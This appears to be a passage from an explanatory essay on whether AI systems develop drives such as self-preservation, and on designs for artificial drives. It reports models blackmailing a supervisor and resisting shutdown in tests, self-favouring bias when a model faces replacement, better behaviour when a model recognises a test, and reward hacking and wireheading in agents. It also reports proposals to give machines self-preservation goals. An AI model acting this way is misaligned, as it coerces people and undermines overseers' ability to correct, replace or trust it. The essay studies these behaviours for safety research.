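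Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Current AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. This is a good objection to counting goals as if models learned nothing general from training. It does not show that they will learn the right thing about shutdown, which may rarely come up in training.

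### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that intelligence and goals are separate, but thinks Hawkins underestimates how hard adding goals is. Hawkins says nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun instead of working. The robots would need a reward function or something similar to judge their plans, as inborn signals do in Byrnes's model of the brain.

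Byrnes argues that if the judge understood the world well enough to recognise a good Mars colony, it would need motives of its own, and the same problem would arise with the judge. If it were a simple program, it would capture the designers' wishes only roughly. He imagines a machine that runs a company and receives a reward whenever the share price rises. It might make sensible business decisions at first and later discover harmful ways to push up the price.

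The machine could also learn to value things other than what the judge rewards. Byrnes notes that Hawkins's book encourages people to use their neocortex to thwart their old brain. If people can do that, Hawkins has little reason to expect a machine's learned motives to always match its built-in ones.

The judge could be a neural network that has learned to recognise good plans but has no motives of its own. Byrnes allows for this but says he doesn't know how anyone would train it. The harder objection for him is that a capable machine may not need rewards at all, because a system can learn a great deal just by predicting text. He replies that prediction can supply answers that come to mind at once, but solving a hard problem requires learning which lines of thought to pursue. Later developments mostly support him, since leading language models now learn to reason partly through rewards for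 correct answers, though nobody knows whether prediction alone could have made them as capable.

### Tests of language models

Language models have nothing that corresponds to a hypothalamus. They first learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. Most of this text was written by people who want to live, and some of it describes machines that want to survive. Developers then train the models further with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, they reward answers that people prefer.

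In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models fictional company emails from which a model could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company's Claude Opus 4 model did so up to 96% of the time. According to The Jerusalem Post, models from other developers behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm.

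These rates do not measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was for policymakers and needed results "visceral enough to land with people".

In a test that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the instructions also asked the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

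Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency in models' choices. They told a model that it was an AI system in use, showed it the test scores of a slightly better replacement and asked whether to switch. Then they presented the same scores but told the model that it was the replacement. They measured the share of scenarios in which the model favored itself both times, by keeping the old system when told it was that system and switching when told it was the replacement.

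Of 23 models, 13 scored above 40% over 1,000 scenarios. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also vote against itself in both roles just as often. The researchers hardly ever saw that, so chance does not explain the high scores. The bias was greatest when the replacement was only slightly better. It persisted in six models when the researchers described the old system as a known security risk.

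The researchers also added various sentences to the instructions for two versions of one model, Qwen3-30B.

| Added information | Score without extended reasoning | Score with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
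| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The test may not measure self-preservation. Models given the role of the replacement argued for installing it, even though it wasn't running yet and had nothing to preserve. They may have been arguing for whichever side the researchers gave them. However, when models judged as outsiders, their verdicts were closer to those they gave as the replacement than to those they gave as the system in use. This suggests that being the system in use distorted their judgement more.

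A low score can also be misleading. In a version with real models and real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to let almost any rival replace it, including some with worse results. It may have been deferring to the challenger rather than weighing the evidence.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous tendencies in AI and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models have the tendency. No study had strong evidence that its results would carry over to real use. The review covers only models available by mid-2025, and today's leading models are considerably more capable.

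### Imitation

Anthropic's researchers now think that Claude's blackmail came mainly from the text it first learned to predict. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often would. Its later safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not prepare it to act on its own with software tools. In a related test where a model could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

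To test the idea, the researchers trained models on invented stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Although the stories were not about blackmail, training on a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later training with rewards. Training on examples of Claude refusing to misbehave in similar tests was less effective alone, lowering the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained Claude's values, the rate fell to 3%.

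Other experiments show that text can shape this behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers in which an AI treated its continued operation as worth preserving. In new conversations, their responses included arguments against shutdown, such as the loss of unfinished work. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

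This is the best experimental support for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the text and the behaviour changed with it. But good stories might suppress blackmail even if science fiction did little to cause it. Rewards may matter too. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. That study used questionnaires and older models, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's results.

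### Conflicting instructions

Schlatter's models were instructed to solve the problems, and at first no instruction gave shutdown priority, so they may have continued only because they interpreted the task that way. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by telling three leading models exactly how to comply with the shutdown. The resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the purpose was to wipe them and install a more capable system, which should have increased resistance in a model with a strong drive to survive.

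Unclear instructions therefore explain most of the resistance in that test, though not all of Grok 4's. They do not explain the blackmail, since models often blackmailed despite clear instructions not to cause harm.

### Instrumental reasoning

Some models in the blackmail test wrote that making the threat was their best chance of staying in operation and achieving their goals. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of reasoning, but a model's written reasoning does not always reliably explain why it acted. The reasoning might also be part of the story the model was imitating.

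Migliarini's results fit the prediction less well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 69.8% when it reasoned briefly and 37.9% when it reasoned at length. If the bias came from working out how to survive, more reasoning should probably have strengthened it. The paper on Qwen3.5 also mentions experiments in which models acted to preserve a different model. Concern for its own survival would not obviously lead a model to do that, although keeping another model running could help it achieve some goal.

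Imitation and instrumental reasoning are also compatible. A model could learn from human writing that someone who wants to finish a job must stay alive, and then apply this to itself.

### Awareness of the test

Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than they would elsewhere. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of trials where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of trials where it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so something else about the trials could have affected both the belief and the behaviour. But the difference is large, and suggests that such tests can understate how often models would behave harmfully outside them.

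Migliarini's evidence on this is less clear. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen that it was in an evaluation lowered its score by 13.5 points, but its scores without that sentence had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. The version without extended reasoning did slightly worse when given the same sentence.

The problem also affects recent good results. Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to Anthropic's May 2026 report never resorted to blackmail in the original test, but newer models' training data may have included descriptions of that test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were also trained on similar scenarios, including some about avoiding shutdown, which may help explain why they had the two lowest scores in Migliarini's study. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic says its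 audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

### What this means for Hawkins's claim

Hawkins says machines will lack such drives unless people purposely put them there. That looks too reassuring, because the behaviour can come from the training data. Nobody at Anthropic set out to make Claude resist shutdown. Hawkins could reply that language models are not built like the neocortex, and that writing as if one wants to live is different from wanting to live. The second point is fair, and none of these tests shows that a model has a lasting motive to survive. But a supervisor who receives the threat has the same problem whether or not the model has that motive.

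There is much less evidence about whether models seek resources. The experiments on shutdown and replacement do not measure whether a model gathers money or computing power beyond what its task requires, and Uuk and colleagues did not assess this as a separate tendency. A direct test would resemble Hsee's experiment with chocolates. Researchers could give a model a task with a fixed, modest cost, let it earn more than that, and see whether it stops earning once it has enough.

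## Proposals for designing artificial drives

An AI that learns from rewards needs a reward function, which its designers can define however they like. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a defeat, and it developed all its strategies from that reward. Most of what people want from an AI is much harder to score than chess.

Chen and Macosko suggest that today's AI has something like the brain's learning subsystem but too little of the steering subsystem. Developers improve language models mainly by adding parameters, data and computing time, and only afterwards adjust their behaviour with RLHF. Chen and Macosko think AI may be hard to align with people's intentions because it has nothing as elaborate as an animal's many opposing drives to specify its objectives.

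Adam Marblestone, who works on both neuroscience and AI, argues in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored training signals. Evolution could not just reward survival, he points out, because the signal would come too late for an animal to learn from it. Animals instead find many intermediate things rewarding, such as warmth and play, and beavers may get a reward for picking up sticks. Marblestone wants neuroscientists to find these signals and work out how the rest of the brain learns from them.

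The agreement between these researchers is weaker support than it seems, because Chen and Macosko took the idea of two subsystems from Byrnes and discussed their work with Marblestone. The claim that current rewards are so simple is also debatable. The reward model in RLHF is usually a large neural network trained on many human judgements, so it can respond to far more than a win or a loss.

A richer reward function can also give a learner more opportunities for reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the designer wanted. In a 2016 example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program earned more points by driving in circles and repeatedly collecting the same power-ups than by finishing the race.

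Evolved drives also misfire, as Chen and Macosko illustrate with people's appetite for sugar, addictive drugs and social media. They also describe caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the caribou keep to their old schedule and miss the best food. A reward function modelled on the brain could fail in the same way when conditions change.

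### Leaving drives out

One proposal is to copy the cortex but not the structures below it, as in the question-answering tool AIs that Hawkins's argument inspired. This design relies on the finding that drives such as hunger and aggression depend heavily on structures outside the cortex.

A tool would still need a way to decide what to learn. Its designers would add a novelty detector, perhaps one that counts how often the tool has had each experience. They would also measure its progress, so that it stopped attempting tasks it could not learn, and limit the time it spent on any question. Human experts would teach each tool for years and keep testing it after release, for example by altering its data or asking it malicious questions.

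The novelty detector is effectively a drive, and artificial curiosity can hinder learning. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded a program for encountering things it could not predict. When they gave it a virtual television and a way to change the channel, its learning slowed drastically. The tool's measure of progress might prevent this, since random pictures never become more predictable.

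Competition is a bigger problem. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that an AI with no preferences about the future would achieve little, and that a less cautious company would soon build one with such preferences. Developers have already turned language models that answered questions into agents that carry out long tasks, which supports his point. The tool design is only a sketch, because nobody has yet built the artificial neocortex it requires.

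### Needs with setpoints

Another proposal models artificial drives on hunger and thirst. Under the setpoint formula, more is not always better, so an agent has one less reason to accumulate things without limit. It could still stockpile resources to make sure it never fell short, as pregnant hamsters do with food.

Researchers have tested this idea in simulations. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent learned to keep its internal resources close to their setpoints in an unfamiliar environment. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents made of several sub-agents that each learn to satisfy one need. The sub-agents compete to choose the next action, much as separate drives compete in an animal.

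Metoyer tested whether an agent would game a reward of this kind. The agent had to find a key in a small simulated world, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's drive was the sum of their squares, so it began at 0.75. The agent received a reward for any fall in its drive and another for reaching the goal.

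The total reward an agent can get from meeting its needs is limited. Suppose the drive falls from 0.75 to 0.3, rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0. The agent gains 0.45, loses 0.2 and gains 0.5, for a total of 0.75. The total always equals the starting drive minus the final drive, so here it cannot exceed 0.75. Gaming such a reward should therefore hardly be worthwhile.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it is a form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. Agents without the action learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, but agents with it did so in 2 of 80. In a second task, agents without the action succeeded in all 20 runs, and agents with it failed in all 20.

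The reward function did not favour this failure, since an agent that reset its needs once or twice and still reached the goal could have earned about twice as much reward as these agents did. The agents behaved almost randomly and in some settings used the reset less often than chance, unlike Olds's rats, which pressed their pedal compulsively. Metoyer concludes that the agents never learned the task. This is probably because picking up the key brings little relief to an agent whose needs are already near zero, so it loses a useful learning signal.

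In one setting, deducting 0.1 points for each reset got the agent to do the task again in all 20 runs, whereas deducting 0.01 did so in only 3. Designers can add such a penalty only if they know about the shortcut. Fast-growing needs caused problems even without a reset. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 agents ended up picking up the key repeatedly, although they would have earned more by reaching the goal. This habit did not last in the second task, so it is unclear how common it would be elsewhere.

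Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a similar balancing problem in words. At each of 100 steps, a model chose how much to add to a number that also drifted at random. It lost points if the number was more than 10 away from its target. Both models mostly succeeded with one number. With two independent numbers, they often succeeded for a while, then kept adding to one of them long after it had passed its target.

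In one run, GPT-4o mini kept adding to one number until it was almost 11,000 above its target of 100, while keeping the other close to target. In another task, the models had to divide ten units per step between two goals, each of which yielded less as its total grew. Both models tended to put everything into one goal. A hint about balance reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

Since the models were losing points, this was not reward hacking. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier answers or defaulting to maximising. They mainly report selected runs, without overall failure rates, and both models date from 2024. The setpoints were also given only as instructions in the text, so a model whose training had rewarded balance might behave differently.

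An earlier test also suggests that interacting quantities are harder to manage. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), groups of language models had to share a resource without exhausting it. No model succeeded in every run. The models did better with a fishery, where they only had to track the fish, than with a pasture, where the grass and the sheep affected each other.

### LeCun's cost module

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an AI with built-in drives and a learned model of the world. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a "cost module" that calculates the agent's level of discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a broken rule. The other, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

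Before acting, the agent would use its world model to simulate the results of several possible actions and choose those with the lowest predicted cost. Slides from a talk by LeCun (2022) also show how the agent could turn a planned sequence of actions into a quick response that needs no planning, much as a person's practised skill becomes automatic. LeCun labels the fixed costs "hard-wired drives and behaviors". The design resembles Byrnes's model of the brain, with the critic corresponding to the thought assessors.

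It also has the same grounding problem. A sensor can detect damage to the agent fairly easily, but not unkindness to a person. A fixed module that looked for unkindness in raw camera images would make crude mistakes. If it used concepts from the world model instead, those concepts would change as the agent learned, and the module's fixed rule might no longer pick out unkindness.

Making the reward function unchangeable does not prevent wireheading. Metoyer's reset action left the function intact but changed the needs it measured. An agent with an unchangeable penalty for damage could similarly lower its discomfort by blocking its damage sensor. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to protect itself, which designers might not want.

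LeCun's proposal is a plan for future research and does not test whether an agent with such costs would behave well. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quotes LeCun's description of it as a position paper setting out a "vision".

### Social instincts

Byrnes contrasts two ways to design an AI's motivations. Designers could try to make the AI want something specific, such as to invent a better solar cell or to do whatever its supervisor wants. Or they could give it social instincts, something like the inborn reactions behind human compassion and friendship, and let it develop its own values as it learns.

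An AI with a goal chosen by its designers might care about nothing else, so a mistake in the goal could be disastrous. An AI with social instincts might avoid hurting people even in situations its designers never considered. But its designers would have less control over what it wanted, and it might come to want independence from them.

The idea draws on experiments showing that particular cells in the rodent hypothalamus promote parental care and other social behaviour. Human social instincts also include envy, which designers would presumably leave out. That may be difficult, because in Byrnes's model envy and sympathy both depend on detecting what another person feels.

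Nobody yet knows how to write such a reward function. Byrnes wants more researchers to study reward functions themselves, because the field has concentrated on maximising them. He also warns against relying on trial and error. Designers can now turn off an AI that behaves badly, change its rewards and try again, but an AI that plans well enough to expect this might hide its intentions. A careful upbringing may not be enough either, since an AI that keeps learning could change after it leaves its training environment, as children often do after leaving home.

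Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, ran a small test of an artificial social drive. One simulated agent had access to food and could eat it or pass it to a partner that had none. In some versions the first agent could see how hungry its partner was. In others, half of the partner's need counted as part of its own:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

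In one version, each drive was the square of the distance from a setpoint. Suppose the agent is 0.2 short of energy, its partner is 0.6 short, and a piece of food supplies 0.1. Eating lowers the agent's drive from 0.04 to 0.01, a gain of 0.03. Passing the food lowers the partner's drive from 0.36 to 0.25. The agent counts half of that fall, 0.055, as its own gain, so it gains more by sharing the food than by eating it.

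The agents learned to share food only when the partner's need counted as their own. Seeing that the partner was hungry made no difference by itself. Agents that both saw the need and had it count as their own were better at passing food when the partner was low on energy. This usefully shows that information about others does not produce concern for them, though the sharing is unsurprising when the reward function directly rewards it.

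Agents could also learn to infer their partner's need from its outward expression. They did this by learning how their own expressions related to their own needs, which worked because both agents expressed need in exactly the same way. The method would be harder to apply to people, because people and machines express need differently. An AI could also learn to make a person look content instead of helping them.

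In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped establish modern AI, proposed a more specific social drive for AI systems: "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his argument that intelligent AI agents will develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control. He doubts that people can dominate such systems. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He expects that most caring AIs would not want to lose the instinct, because they would not want people to die.

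Geoffrey Hinton wants research to aim at more than making machines smarter, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. How to build a nurturing instinct remains an open question. Parental care in animals also comes with behaviour that people might not want to copy; female mice with pups, for instance, attack intruders. A human mother overrules her child when she thinks she knows better, so a maternal AI might protect people while taking decisions away from them.

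Marblestone thinks Hinton's idea could become a real, though speculative, research programme. Neuroscientists could compare the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He expects this to require large brain-mapping projects. He also warns that even a full understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not show how to steer a superintelligent machine.

### Machines that must maintain their own bodies

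In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man, who co-wrote the food-sharing study, and the neurologist Antonio Damasio argue that an intelligent machine should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation. Living things pursue this goal when they regulate their temperature or blood sugar.

Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a robot would have to understand its own internal state to recognise threats. Man and Damasio propose combining soft robotics with deep learning. Flexible materials with built-in sensors could register strain or damage, and a neural network could learn which events caused it. Their article is a proposal, but Yoshida and Man have tried out part of the idea in simulations. In one, an agent that ran too low on energy could not move until its partner fed it.

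A robot that looks after its body could be more reliable in places where its designers could not foresee every danger. But it would also have a lasting reason to resist shutdown. Unlike Russell's coffee robot, a robot with self-preservation as its main goal would never complete its task. Adding concern for others might help, but Yoshida and Man's formula still gives the agent's own need twice the weight of its partner's.

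Man and Damasio hope that such machines might have something like feelings, because they regard feelings as signals that help keep the body healthy. Self-protective behaviour would not show that a machine had anything like feelings. A few lines of code can make a simulated agent keep its energy near a setpoint, and hardly anyone would infer that it feels hungry.

Under Panksepp's theory, researchers would also look for a machine equivalent of the circuits below the cortex, while under LeDoux's they would look for an equivalent of the cortex itself. Neither theory settles whether a machine could have feelings. If it could, damage might make it suffer, and its owners would have to consider its welfare as well as their own safety. Someone who only wanted a robot to avoid breaking could give it a simpler rule, such as to stop and call for repairs when a sensor detects damage.
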